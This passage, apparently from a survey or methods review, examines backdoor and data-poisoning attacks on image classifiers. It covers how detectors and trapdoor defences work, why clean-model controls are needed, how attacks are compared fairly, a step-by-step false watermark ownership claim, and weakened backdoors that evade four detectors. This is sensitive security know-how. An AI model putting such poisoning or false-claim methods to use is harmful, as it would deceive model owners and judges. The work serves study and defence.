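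The two studies differ on which poisoned pictures resist perturbation, though both used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues' ranking detected 97.26% of the pictures with a blended trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger's filter detected almost none, because a perturbation budget of 2/255 was enough to change their labels. Zhao and Wressnegger blended the trigger at only 10% opacity, and a stronger blend would be harder to undo, which might explain some of the gap. This matters more for Yin and colleagues' method, which doesn't have adversarial training as a backup.

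Both methods face a harder test when an attack poisons few pictures. Attacks succeeded more often against Yin and colleagues' method when only 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 pictures) was poisoned. Neither study tested its full defence below that rate, though the Narcissus attack needed only 25 pictures and Checkerboard 20.

### Detectors of adversarial examples

Some defences leave the model alone and inspect each input as it arrives. Jin and colleagues took four detectors designed for adversarial examples and tried them on triggered pictures:

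- **Model mutation** adds random noise to the model's weights many times and counts how often the label changes.
- **Activation space** predicts a label from each layer's activations and looks for unusual switches between layers.
- **Kernel density** compares the picture's final features φ(x) with those of clean pictures xᵢ that have the same label. It averages exp(−‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(x)‖²/σ²), which is low if the picture lies far from the others. The constant σ sets how quickly the value falls with distance.
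- **Local intrinsic dimensionality** uses the distances to the picture's nearest neighbours in several layers, which follow a different pattern for adversarial examples.

They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random malicious picture a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In each cell, the first figure is for adversarial examples from an attack that seeks the smallest successful change, and the second is for triggered pictures.

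| Model and trigger | Model mutation | Activation space | Kernel density | Local dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, white square | 0.98 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| Road signs, white square | 0.94 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.99 |
| Faces, square | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.88 |
| Faces, watermark over the whole picture | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.76 |

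The two detectors based on distances between features were better at detecting pictures with square triggers than the adversarial examples they were designed for. Jin and colleagues attribute this to triggered pictures lying further from clean ones. The watermark was harder to detect, and only the activation-space detector stayed above 0.9.

Model mutation detects triggered pictures only if the test for adversarial examples is reversed. An adversarial example that barely crosses a class boundary changes label when the model's weights shift slightly, so the detector flags pictures whose labels change. A triggered picture's label is more stable than a clean one's, so Jin and colleagues add much more noise to the weights and flag pictures whose labels stay the same.

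Defences that lack such a reversal fail for the same reason. One defence classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. This often recovers the true label of an adversarial example, but noisy copies of a triggered picture mostly keep the target label. Another defence reduces the number of colours or smooths the picture, then checks whether the model's confidence changes, but the confidence barely changes for triggered pictures.

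### Backdoors as traps

A defender can also plant backdoors to catch adversarial examples. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, train a model to respond to a secret pattern, called a trapdoor, for each label they want to protect. An attacker who follows the gradient towards a protected label should run into its trapdoor, because that is the easiest route. The defender records the activations that each trapdoor causes and rejects any input that produces similar ones.

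A bright patch in the corner of an image would make a poor trapdoor against PGD with a limit on the change to each pixel value, because the attack can barely brighten the corner. A faint pattern across the whole image works better because PGD can add it at full strength. Most of the perturbation's effect then comes from the model's response to that pattern, which the defender is watching for.

Shan and colleagues report detecting PGD and several other attacks with high accuracy and hardly any effect on normal classification. They assume that the attacker has the model's weights but not the training data or the detector. Such an attacker gains little by removing the trapdoors from a copy of the model, because adversarial examples made on the cleaned copy didn't transfer to the protected model.

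However, a trapdoor doesn't remove the model's ordinary weaknesses. An attacker who works out the faint pattern can choose a perturbation that avoids it. In the cat-and-dog classifier, this perturbation would work about as well as FGSM did without a trapdoor, as long as the pattern is unrelated to the ordinary weights.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, broke the basic version with perturbations no larger than the original tests had allowed. The detector caught none of the adversarial examples, and its AUC fell to 0.02, meaning it almost always scored them as less suspicious than clean pictures. Carlini had early access to the code and published a two-and-a-half-hour screen recording of the whole process. Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and checking more layers, which stopped this attack. They acknowledge that attacks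 designed around trapdoors weaken the defence, and describe their results on countering such attacks as preliminary.

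## What shows that a new backdoor is more than an adversarial perturbation?

A model with a planted trapdoor or backdoor is still vulnerable to ordinary adversarial perturbations. So when a poisoned model gives the target label to pictures with a trigger, the same trigger might also have fooled the model if it had been trained on clean data. This is unlikely for a yellow square but plausible for a trigger computed with PGD.

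The direct test is to compare the poisoned model with a clean-model control. The researcher trains a second model in the same way but without the poison, then measures how often each model gives the target label on the same triggered pictures. Under the counterfactual definition of a backdoor, the difference between the two rates is the effect of the poisoning.

### The control on four triggers

Huang and colleagues ran this control on their own attack, whose triggers are targeted PGD perturbations. They trained two clean CIFAR-10 networks from different random starting weights. One computed the perturbations and the other served only for testing, so the perturbations had to transfer. They then poisoned 1% of the training data with false labels, trained a network on it, and tested that network too. They repeated this with three other triggers, always with a single target class:

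| Trigger | Success on a clean model | Success after poisoning | Added by poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD towards the target class | 74.82% | 99.91% | 25.09 points |
| BadNets corner patch | 0.52% | 99.87% | 99.35 points |
| Marksman | 0.63% | 32.77% | 32.14 points |
| PGD away from the target class | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |

Marksman uses a trained network to generate a faint trigger for each picture. Its inventors assumed an attacker who controls training, but here the attacker only poisons data.

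The four triggers cover all three of Huang and colleagues' categories: positive, neutral and negative. Formally, if θ stands for the weights of a clean model, a trigger δ is positive for a picture x and a target t when

J(θ, x + δ, t) < J(θ, x, t)

For a negative trigger, the inequality is reversed. The category depends on the trigger, picture and target together, so a pattern that is positive for "horse" may be negative for "frog". The positive and neutral categories overlap a little, because a pattern can lower the loss slightly without changing any label. In practice, a trigger's success rate on a clean model shows how strongly positive it is.

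Even a neutral trigger will have a success rate slightly above zero on a clean model, because the model sometimes mistakes ordinary pictures for the target class. Huang and colleagues' clean network labels 94.32% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 0.63% of pictures to any given wrong class without a trigger. The clean-model rates for the patch and for Marksman are about what ordinary mistakes would produce.

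The PGD trigger and the patch succeeded equally often after poisoning, but compared with the control, poisoning added four times as many points to the patch's success rate as to the PGD trigger's. Poisoning also added more to Marksman's success rate than to the PGD trigger's, although Marksman succeeded only a third as often.

Huang and colleagues write in their main text that perturbations of this kind have a low success rate without poisoning. That is hard to reconcile with the 74.82% success rate, which they call high in the appendix.

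### How much of the success comes from poisoning?

Subtracting the clean-model rate from the poisoned-model rate gives 25.1 points for the PGD trigger, about a quarter of its final success rate. This difference understates the effect of poisoning because the high clean-model rate left little room for an increase. Of the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures outside the target class, the trigger alone would flip about 6,734 to the target label, leaving 2,266. After poisoning, only about 8 were not flipped. If the pictures that the trigger alone would flip stayed flipped, poisoning flipped 25.09/25.18 of the rest, or 99.6%.

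An attacker deciding whether poisoning is worth the effort needs the first figure, because three quarters of the success is available without poisoning. Someone who wants to know whether the model learned to respond to the trigger needs the second.

The second figure depends on the assumption about pictures that were already flipped, since two networks can fail on different pictures. Let a be the trigger's success rate on the clean model and b its rate on the poisoned one, with b larger than a. The share of pictures that the trigger flips only on the poisoned model is at least b − a and at most the smaller of 1 − a and b. For the PGD trigger, this share is between 25.09% and 25.18%, so the assumption hardly matters.

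This uncertainty matters much more when both rates are further from 100%. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, 40.89% of the pictures fooled the clean model and 81.57% fooled the poisoned one, so anywhere from 40.68% to 59.11% could have fooled only the poisoned model. Researchers can remove the uncertainty by counting how many pictures fool both models, only one, or neither.

If a picture fools both the clean model and the poisoned one, these counts can't show whether the poisoned model mislabels it because of the backdoor or for the same reason the clean model does. Finding out requires looking at the poisoned model's activations.

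### Matching the budget and the surrogate

The clean-model rate depends on how large the perturbation is and where it comes from. Huang and colleagues repeated the control with perturbations from four surrogates, using ten steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. The victim was always a PreResNet18:

| Surrogate | Success on a clean model | Success after poisoning | Added by poisoning | Share of remaining failures removed |
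|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.89% | 81.57% | 40.68 points | 69% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.80% | 84.06% | 40.26 points | 72% |
| ResNet18 | 61.36% | 96.82% | 35.46 points | 92% |
| PreResNet18 | 75.52% | 96.52% | 21.00 points | 86% |

The last column again assumes that flipped pictures stay flipped. Poisoning added 34.35 points on average. It added most when the surrogate was least like the victim, so it is most useful to an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture. The estimate would have been 21 points if only the PreResNet18 surrogate had been tested, and 41 with only EfficientNet-B0.

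Huang and colleagues' main experiments used a larger budget, about 13/255. At that budget, the poisoned PreResNet18 gave the target label 94.2% of the time, averaged over the same four surrogates. That is 38.8 points above the clean-model average of 55.4% at 8/255. But the larger perturbation should fool the clean model more often too, so poisoning probably accounts for less than 38.8 points. The paper doesn't report the clean-model rate at 13/255, which is needed to calculate the contribution of poisoning.

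The four-trigger comparison has no stated budget, but its clean-model rate of 74.82% is so close to the surrogate test's 75.52% that both probably used 8/255.

A control that applies the trigger to a clean model should use the trigger's test-time strength. Narcissus limits its trigger to 16/255 during training but triples it at test time, so a control at 16/255 would miss most of what the tripled trigger might do to that model.

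### Could a perturbation attack have done as well?

The clean-model control tests one particular trigger. Showing that a backdoor is a real advance over perturbation attacks also requires comparing it with the best perturbation attack possible without poisoning. In a fair comparison, the perturbation attacker has the same data, knowledge of the architecture, budget and target as the poisoner, but can't add training examples.

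FGSM is the easiest baseline to beat, because its single step often isn't enough to reach a particular target class. If a backdoor succeeds 90% of the time and FGSM succeeds 20% of the time, the gap may only reflect FGSM's weakness as a targeted attack.

BIM isn't always stronger than FGSM when the perturbation has to transfer to another model. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) gives the usual view that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks on the surrogate, the model used to compute the perturbation, but transfer less well. The repeated steps fit the perturbation to details of the surrogate that other models don't share. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) found this effect in models that process sound and video together. BIM transferred less well as the number of steps grew, and it didn't always beat FGSM even on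 the surrogate. Adding momentum, which carries part of the previous steps' direction into the next one, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

With a good enough method, extra rounds can still improve transfer a great deal, so one-step attacks aren't necessarily the best choice. Many of the stronger methods are BIM with additions such as momentum or random changes to the picture at each round, according to *Everywhere Attack* (2025). *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) ran targeted attacks on six commercial models that take both pictures and text. The average success rate rose from 69.5% with 100 rounds to 85.5% with 300, but was slightly lower with 400 (82.5%) and 500 (84.5%).

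Huang and colleagues' ten steps are therefore a fair control for their own trigger, but they may understate what a perturbation could do to a clean model. A stronger transfer attack would probably raise the clean-model rates, which range from 41% to 76%. It might also make a stronger trigger for poisoning, so the gap wouldn't necessarily shrink.

The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the choice of attack. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) found that targeted perturbations usually transferred better from a slightly adversarially trained surrogate. With that surrogate, a refinement to the attack raised its success rate against one victim from 26.1% to 34.2%. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), an attacker allowed to use a defended surrogate caused 3.73 times as much expected accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, and 2.15 times as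 much on ImageNet, as an attacker who was not. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa trained 36 models to study the same question in *Defense That Attacks* (2025). They argue that robustness tests should also measure how well perturbations computed on a model transfer to other models.

Results also vary with the victim network. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports success rates for transferred, untargeted PGD attacks ranging from 75% on AlexNet, a small, old network, to 92% on a much larger one. Perturbations computed on simple networks tended to transfer best, so the most accurate surrogate may be a poor choice.

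It is easy to give the perturbation attacker too much or too little access for a fair comparison. Chen and colleagues' poisoner never sees the face recogniser, so comparing that attack with PGD on the recogniser's own gradients would unfairly favour the perturbation attacker. Huang and colleagues' poisoner has the whole clean training set, so a perturbation attacker without it would be at an unfair disadvantage. Such mismatches occur even in research on perturbations alone. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that the popular way of testing transferable attacks relies on knowledge a true black-box attacker wouldn't have. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed hundreds of papers and found no standard way of evaluating these attacks, which can bias comparisons.

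The backdoor and the perturbation must also be compared on the same goal. A transferred perturbation produces some wrong label much more easily than a chosen one, so comparing its untargeted fooling rate with the success rate of a single-target backdoor would overstate how well the perturbation does.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-imaging models, offers a workable template for baseline attacks. It tests FGSM, BIM, PGD, three variants that stabilise the gradient between steps, and an attack on several surrogate models at once, each at five perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. A backdoor researcher could run targeted versions of these attacks on clean models and compare the new backdoor with the best of them at each budget.

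### When the trigger comes from the poisoned model

The clean-model control can also make an ordinary perturbation look like a backdoor. A perturbation computed from the poisoned model's gradients may fail on a clean model only because it doesn't transfer well. The gap in success rates might then be just as large if both models were clean.

Huang and colleagues avoided this by computing their triggers on a separate network. When the method requires the poisoned model's gradients, the researcher has to repeat the whole procedure on the clean model and compare the results. The guided attack by Abad and colleagues needs this control.

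### Other explanations to rule out

Poisoning can raise a trigger's success rate without teaching the model to respond to the trigger. In the cat-and-dog classifier, an attacker might add cat pictures that are labelled "dog" but carry no trigger. Training on them could raise the constant b by 0.3, so the cat that scored −0.5 now scores −0.2. An FGSM perturbation of 2/255 is now enough to make the classifier label it a dog, whereas the original classifier required 5/255. The clean-model control would correctly show that the poisoning helped, but it helped only because the false labels raised b, which would make almost any perturbation towards "dog" more effective.

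Each of the following controls deals with an explanation that the clean-model control leaves open:

| Control | Procedure | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger at test time | Show the poisoned model unaltered pictures from other classes | The model gives the target label too readily |
| Random noise | Add noise with the same budget and overall size as the trigger | Any disturbance this large would work |
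| Poison without the trigger | Train on the same pictures and labels but leave the trigger out, then test with it | False labels or hidden features weakened the model |
| Retraining | Repeat with new starting weights, architectures, target classes and choices of poisoned pictures | One unusual model produced the result |
| A range of budgets and poisoning rates | Measure success on clean and poisoned models at each setting | The chosen setting hides what the perturbation does alone |

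When a clean-label attack also perturbs the training pictures, a test that leaves out the trigger should leave the perturbations in place. For Turner and colleagues' attack, the researcher would remove only the corner pattern and keep the PGD perturbations that hide the pictures' features. If the success rate stayed high, the pattern would not be the cause.

A researcher can also plant a fixed random-noise pattern as the trigger, rather than adding noise only at test time. If this works as well as the gradient-based pattern, the poisoning is effective but the gradients contributed nothing. Yu and colleagues' planted noise worked as well as their gradient-based pattern at 32/255.

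Retraining matters because the details of the poisoning can greatly change the result. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of choosing which 25 CIFAR-10 pictures to poison, running Narcissus three times for each. The average success rate was 13.06% with pictures that were typical of their class, 56.16% with random ones and 89.65% with unusual ones. They explain this with the idea behind Turner and colleagues' attack, that a model relies more on the trigger when a picture is hard to recognise.

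The choice of target class can have a similar effect. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted a BadNets patch in CIFAR-100 models, trying nine target classes and poisoning a fifth of the target class each time. With their method of choosing which pictures to poison, the attack's success rate ranged from 46.57% to 96.28%.

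This kind of variation can partly make up for a missing control. If the Narcissus triggers in Nguyen and colleagues' test were equally strong in all three conditions, the clean-model rate was probably no higher than 13%, because poisoning with the trigger shouldn't make a model less responsive to it. Poisoning would then account for at least 76 of the 89.65 points.

A result from Wu and colleagues allows an even tighter estimate. Their trigger reduces the number of blue levels in a picture. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the trigger succeeded 1.37% of the time when they chose which pictures to poison at random. It succeeded 82.54% of the time when they chose pictures that a trial model kept misclassifying during training, also considering how varied the wrong labels were. The trigger and the number of poisoned pictures were the same in both cases, so almost all of the 82.54% must come from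 the poisoning.

Varying the poisoning rate can also show how much a trigger depends on poisoning, though a flat curve is ambiguous. On road signs with false labels, raising the rate from 1% to 10% increased the success of Huang and colleagues' class-specific patches from 23.6% to 94.25%, but that of their PGD triggers only from 85.48% to 95.12%. The model may have already learned the PGD triggers at 1%, or they may have hardly needed poisoning. Only their success rate on a clean model, where the poisoning rate is zero, could distinguish these explanations. The curve is more informative on Tiny ImageNet, where the PGD triggers' success rose from 22.23% to 63.52%, because poisoning must account for at least that 41-point increase.

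### When the clean-model rate is near 100%

If a trigger already fools a clean model almost every time, poisoning can barely raise the success rate. The success rate therefore can't show whether the poisoning had a large effect or none.

To see how this happens, suppose 100 cats have scores spread evenly between −2 and 0 in the cat-and-dog classifier. The trigger is the FGSM pattern, and poisoning doubles its effect without changing the scores of unaltered cats. A trigger of 8/255 raises scores by 0.96 in the clean model and 1.93 in the poisoned one:

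| Trigger strength | Success on the clean model | Success on the poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 24% | 48% | 24 points |
| 8/255 | 48% | 96% | 48 points |
| 16/255 | 96% | 100% | 4 points |

The poisoning is identical in every row, but a researcher who tested only at 16/255 would conclude that it did almost nothing, while one who tested only at 8/255 would find a powerful backdoor.

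One remedy is to compare the models at a smaller budget, where the clean-model rate is well below 100%. Another is to find the smallest budget at which the trigger works on half of the pictures for each model. In this example, it is about 8.3/255 for the clean model and half that for the poisoned one. Comparing the probability that each model assigns to the target label also helps, since it can keep rising after the predicted label has changed.

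If the two models respond alike at every budget, the poisoning has added nothing and the attack is only a perturbation attack. If they differ only at small budgets, the backdoor is real, but its value depends on whether the attacker needs such a faint trigger. At 16/255 in the example, an attacker who skipped the poisoning would succeed on only four fewer cat images in every hundred.

### Who reports the control?

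Reporting is patchy among papers on gradient-based triggers and the attacks that build on them. The table adds the gradient-free checkerboard for comparison.

| Study | Trigger | Success reported | Clean-model rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | PGD, separate for each picture | 99.91% | 74.82% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Narcissus, tripled at test time | 97.36% | 0.44%, but probably not for this trigger |
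| Nguyen and colleagues | Narcissus, chosen pictures | 89.65% | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Narcissus, two chosen pictures | 96.12% | None beside the result |
| Abad and colleagues | Guided perturbation | 92% to 100% | Planted triggers only |
| Yang and colleagues | Checkerboard | 95.72% | At most 5.20% |

The result with two poisoned pictures most needs a control. Two pictures are 0.004% of CIFAR-10's training set, and the fewer pictures an attack requires, the more reason there is to check whether it works with none. Wu and colleagues' comparison of other triggers includes a model trained without poison, but they report only its accuracy and leave its attack success rate blank.

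The low success rates that Nguyen et al. and Yang et al. found in some settings suggest that Narcissus would mostly pass, but they don't replace a direct measurement at 48/255 with the original target class. That measurement would require training only one more model.

### Adversarial examples passed off as watermarks

Mistaking a perturbation for a backdoor can also lead to a false accusation of theft. A company can protect a model with a watermark, a harmless backdoor planted by training the model to give particular wrong labels to a secret set of pictures (the trigger set). If a rival's model gives the same wrong labels, the company can argue that the rival copied its model. Another method, fingerprinting, does not change the model and instead uses adversarial examples that are supposed to work only on that model and its copies.

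*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how a dishonest accuser can exploit this argument. The accuser fills the trigger set with adversarial examples that transfer between models, instead of planting a backdoor. Any independently trained model is then likely to give the listed wrong labels, and a judge who knows only the match rate will conclude that it is a copy.

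In their scenario, the accuser has to register the trigger set with a timestamp before the rival's model exists, so the attack can't use that model at all. The accuser does need data resembling the rival's training data. The attack runs as follows:

1. Train a model of one's own, and several helper models on similar data.
2. Run BIM for 100 rounds on 100 pictures, using the combined loss of all these models so that the perturbations don't depend on one of them.
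3. Register the perturbed pictures and their wrong labels.
4. Wait for a rival to release a model, then accuse the rival of theft.

Liu and colleagues tested this on six ownership schemes, with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table gives results for one scheme, which trains the owner's model on unrelated pictures with random wrong labels. In every row, the accuser's model and the accused model had different architectures and training data, though only Amazon can confirm this for the last row. The judge accepts a claim if the match rate exceeds the threshold.

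| Accused model | Match with the false trigger set | Usual threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| Classifier for ten ImageNet classes | 72.6% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Amazon's Rekognition service | 68.4% | 42.4% | 59.0% |

False claims passed the usual threshold for all six schemes, and in most cases the strict one too. Making a trigger set took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, plus the time to train the helper models. The accuser's model could even be less accurate than the one supposedly derived from it. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model had 75.0% accuracy could falsely claim ownership of one with 86.3%.

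The judge in this scheme tests independent models on the wrong pictures. To set the usual threshold, the judge makes an honest trigger set, measures how often independent models and genuine copies match it, and averages the two rates. Independent models rarely match an honest trigger set, but this doesn't show how often they match the accuser's.

Liu and colleagues' most practical remedy is the clean-model control. The judge trains several independent models and runs the accuser's trigger set on them. If all of them would count as stolen under the test, the judge rejects the claim.

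Other remedies are less reliable. Adversarial training of the accused CIFAR-10 model reduced the match from 94.3% to 32.5% and lowered its accuracy by about three points, but the match was still above the usual threshold of 29.0% in the table. *CBW* (2025), which covers watermarks for speech datasets, notes that an innocent model will sometimes give the target label by chance, so the owner needs a statistical test. Such a test wouldn't stop a false claim by itself, because transferred adversarial examples match far more often than chance. *FIT-Print* (2025) uses targeted fingerprints because targeted perturbations are harder to transfer, and found that adding helper models hardly improved a false claim against its scheme. But targets alone don't guarantee protection, since Liu and colleagues' targeted trigger sets matched 87.6% of the time on ImageNet, more than their untargeted ones.

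*SWAP* (2025) describes the same kind of false claim against soft prompts, not just whole models. Soft prompts are learned inputs that adapt the image-and-text model CLIP to a task.

The clean-model control protects the accused only if the accuser can't use the models involved to design the trigger set. An accuser who can query the judge's independent models could design triggers that don't fool them, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of disputes or making them expensive. Without timestamps, the accuser can wait for the accused's model to appear and compute perturbations that fool it but not independent models. The false trigger set would then pass the control, just as a perturbation computed on a poisoned model can pass for a backdoor.

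## What shows that a new backdoor differs from earlier backdoors?

A paper that presents a "new backdoor" may be claiming a new trigger pattern, a new way of planting the backdoor, a new mechanism inside the model, or better performance. Papers often don't separate these claims, but each needs different evidence. Passing the clean-model control doesn't show that a backdoor is new, because the control tests whether poisoning taught the model to respond to a trigger, and the BadNets corner pixel passes it too.

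In the cat-and-dog classifier, an attacker who lights the top left corner instead of the bottom right one changes only the pattern. Training raises a different weight for the same reason as before. An attacker who keeps the old corner but lights it on perturbed, correctly labelled dogs, as Turner and colleagues did with their corner pattern, changes how the backdoor is planted. The finished classifier may still have the same corner weight of 3. Neither attacker can create a new mechanism, because this classifier only multiplies pixels by weights and adds the results. A deep network could detect a trigger in several ways, so a new backdoor there could use a new mechanism.

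Abbasi and colleagues make similar distinctions in their survey, sorting attacks separately by trigger type, injection stage, labelling and how the model represents the backdoor. An attack can be new in only one of these respects.

### New patterns and new ways of planting

Different patterns can activate the same backdoor, so testing whether a model that has learned an old trigger already responds to the new one is more informative than checking whether anyone has used the new trigger before. Unused triggers are easy to make. For example, any of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture could serve as a new single-pixel trigger.

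Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran tests of this kind in *BackdoorBench*, a shared codebase for comparing 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defences under the same conditions. They planted a BadNets patch in one position and tested it in others. On CIFAR-10, a patch in the top right corner could activate a backdoor planted with a patch in the top left, but patches in the bottom corners could not. This pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100. Models also generally responded to more variants of a trigger as the poisoning rate rose, so the result of such a test depends on the dataset and the poisoning rate.

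To test a claim about a planting method, a researcher has to keep the trigger fixed. Suppose an old trigger succeeds 40% of the time when planted the old way and 45% when planted the new way, while a new trigger succeeds 85% of the time with the old method and 90% with the new one. The new method adds only five points for either trigger. A researcher who compared only the old trigger planted the old way with the new trigger planted the new way would see a 50-point gap, and couldn't tell how much of it came from the planting method. Measuring the method's effect on both triggers requires training all four combinations.

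### Comparing performance fairly

New attacks are often compared with BadNets, Blended, WaNet and Input-Aware, but these four don't all assume the attacker has the same access. Wu and colleagues classify BadNets and Blended as data poisoning, and WaNet and Input-Aware as attacks in which the attacker controls the training process. If a new attack outperforms WaNet when both can only poison data, the result may therefore show only that WaNet needs more access.

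Huang and colleagues ran such a contest on CIFAR-10, using false labels and averaging success over all ten target classes:

| Attack | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' PGD triggers | 98.53% | 99.92% |
| BadNets, one patch per class | 94.71% | 99.60% |
| WaNet, one warp per class | 5.62% | 90.32% |
| Marksman | 0.89% | 37.52% |

Marksman's 0.89% is barely above what the classifier's ordinary mistakes would produce. With correct labels and 10% of the data poisoned, it scored 0.62%. But Marksman was designed for an attacker who controls training and optimises the trigger generator and the classifier in turn, so that each adapts to the other. Huang and colleagues instead used a finished generator to poison data for a new classifier.

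They also point out that WaNet and Marksman normally choose again, for each batch, which pictures to poison. If 10% are poisoned each time, the chance that a picture stays clean through 100 rounds of training is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The model is therefore trained on almost every picture both with and without the trigger, whereas a data poisoner supplies only one version of each.

The comparison is a reasonable guide when the attacker can only poison data, but it doesn't show that PGD triggers would beat Marksman if both attackers controlled training. Even under data poisoning, the PGD triggers' lead over WaNet shrinks from 93 points to under 10 when the poisoning rate rises to 10%. BadNets, the oldest baseline, comes closest to the PGD triggers at both rates.

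**Poisoning rate.** Two attacks with the same stated rate may alter different numbers of pictures. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) defines the rate for clean-label attacks as a share of the target class instead of the whole dataset. With ten equal classes, its rate of 50% is 5% of the data. The definition matters because, at a rate of a tenth of the class, SIG succeeded only 48.18% of the time and another clean-label attack only 1.78%. For WaNet, a stated rate of 50% leaves only 30% of the training pictures unaltered. *BadDet+* (2026), which studies backdoors in object detectors, notes that the meaning of "poisoning rate" varies between attacks. A paper can avoid the confusion by stating how many pictures the attacker altered and in which classes.

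A clean-label attack alters only pictures that already belong to the target class, so it can't always reach the poisoning rate of a dirty-label attack. Each class in CIFAR-100 makes up 1% of the data, so altering every picture in the target class gives a rate of 1%. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, the limit is about 0.1%. A clean-label attack should therefore be compared with other clean-label attacks, or with dirty-label attacks that alter equally few pictures.

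**Visibility.** A stronger trigger usually works better, so a new attack can outperform earlier ones by using a more visible trigger. Wu and colleagues found that Input-Aware triggers are often highly visible because nothing limits the generator's output. A limit on pixel changes isn't enough to compare all triggers. For example, WaNet can shift a sharp edge by a fraction of a pixel, which changes some brightness values a lot but is hard to notice. Measures of structural similarity between the clean and altered images are more suitable for such triggers. Wu and colleagues used several measures of image quality.

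Researchers should test every attack with the same network, training schedule and data augmentation. In BackdoorBench, SSBA, WaNet and BPP generally did worse on a VGG network than on networks with residual connections, which let information skip layers. WaNet also works well only when its grid size, which controls how finely the warp varies, is large enough. If researchers tune their own attack but leave WaNet on default settings, the difference they measure is partly due to the tuning.

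Wu and colleagues report that an attack's success often varies a lot when they repeat it with different randomly chosen pictures to poison. The choice of pictures mattered more at a poisoning rate of 1% than at 10%, so repeated runs are most important for attacks said to need few poisoned pictures. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) sets a good example by running each experiment with five random seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation. It also counts success only on inputs that the backdoored model classified correctly without the trigger, which excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

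### What do published comparisons leave out?

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that the results of poisoning and backdoor attacks depend heavily on the test setup, and that researchers had not tested methods with identical goals in consistent settings.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, looked at how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. They collected 181 papers published at nine leading AI and security conferences from 2018 to 2025, and added two popular defences from elsewhere, for a total of 183. Their main counts are:

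- About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on ImageNet-1K.
- About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.
- Nine of the 183 reported how stealthy the attacks were.
- About 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

These papers used BadNets and Blended most often. Many didn't report how well the attack worked without the defence, so a reader can't tell whether the defence stopped a strong attack or one that was already failing. Although these counts come from papers about defences rather than papers proposing attacks, they show how little is known about the older attacks outside a few easy settings.

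The review's own experiments show how much the setting matters. The table gives average success rates for five attacks on an undefended ResNet-18. AdvDoor's trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.91% | 97.41% | 79.66% |
| Blended | 100.00% | 51.24% | 84.67% |
| WaNet | 56.41% | 47.87% | 49.01% |
| AdvDoor | 5.85% | 99.22% | 0.02% |
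| Narcissus | 0.07% | 83.96% | 0.72% |

A new attack with a success rate of 90% would score 84 points higher than AdvDoor on MNIST but 9 points lower on CIFAR-100. AdvDoor and Narcissus, the two attacks with perturbation-based triggers, each succeeded on only one of the three datasets. The small number of pictures in each class may partly explain why Narcissus failed on ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues also repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of them.

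### Is a high success rate the right measure?

Even a fair comparison of success rates assumes that attackers want the highest rate they can get. Riaz and Yu (2026) argue in *Low-ASR Backdoors* that an attacker may prefer a low rate, because a backdoor that rarely works is harder to detect.

The attacker supplies a finished model, which they prepare in two stages. They first plant an ordinary backdoor, then continue training on correctly labeled pictures that carry the same trigger. This weakens the model's response to the trigger, and the attacker stops when the success rate falls below a chosen limit. The trigger, target class and architecture stay the same, so the backdoor differs from earlier ones in how it is planted.

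Riaz and Yu tested four detection methods on the models before and after this weakening. All four detected the original backdoors and missed the weakened ones. FreeEagle flags a CIFAR-10 model if its anomaly score exceeds 1, and the score fell from 2.511 to 0.219. DeBackdoor searches for the most effective trigger. On CIFAR-10, the strength of the best one it found fell from 0.91 to 0.16, close to the 0.11 for a clean model.

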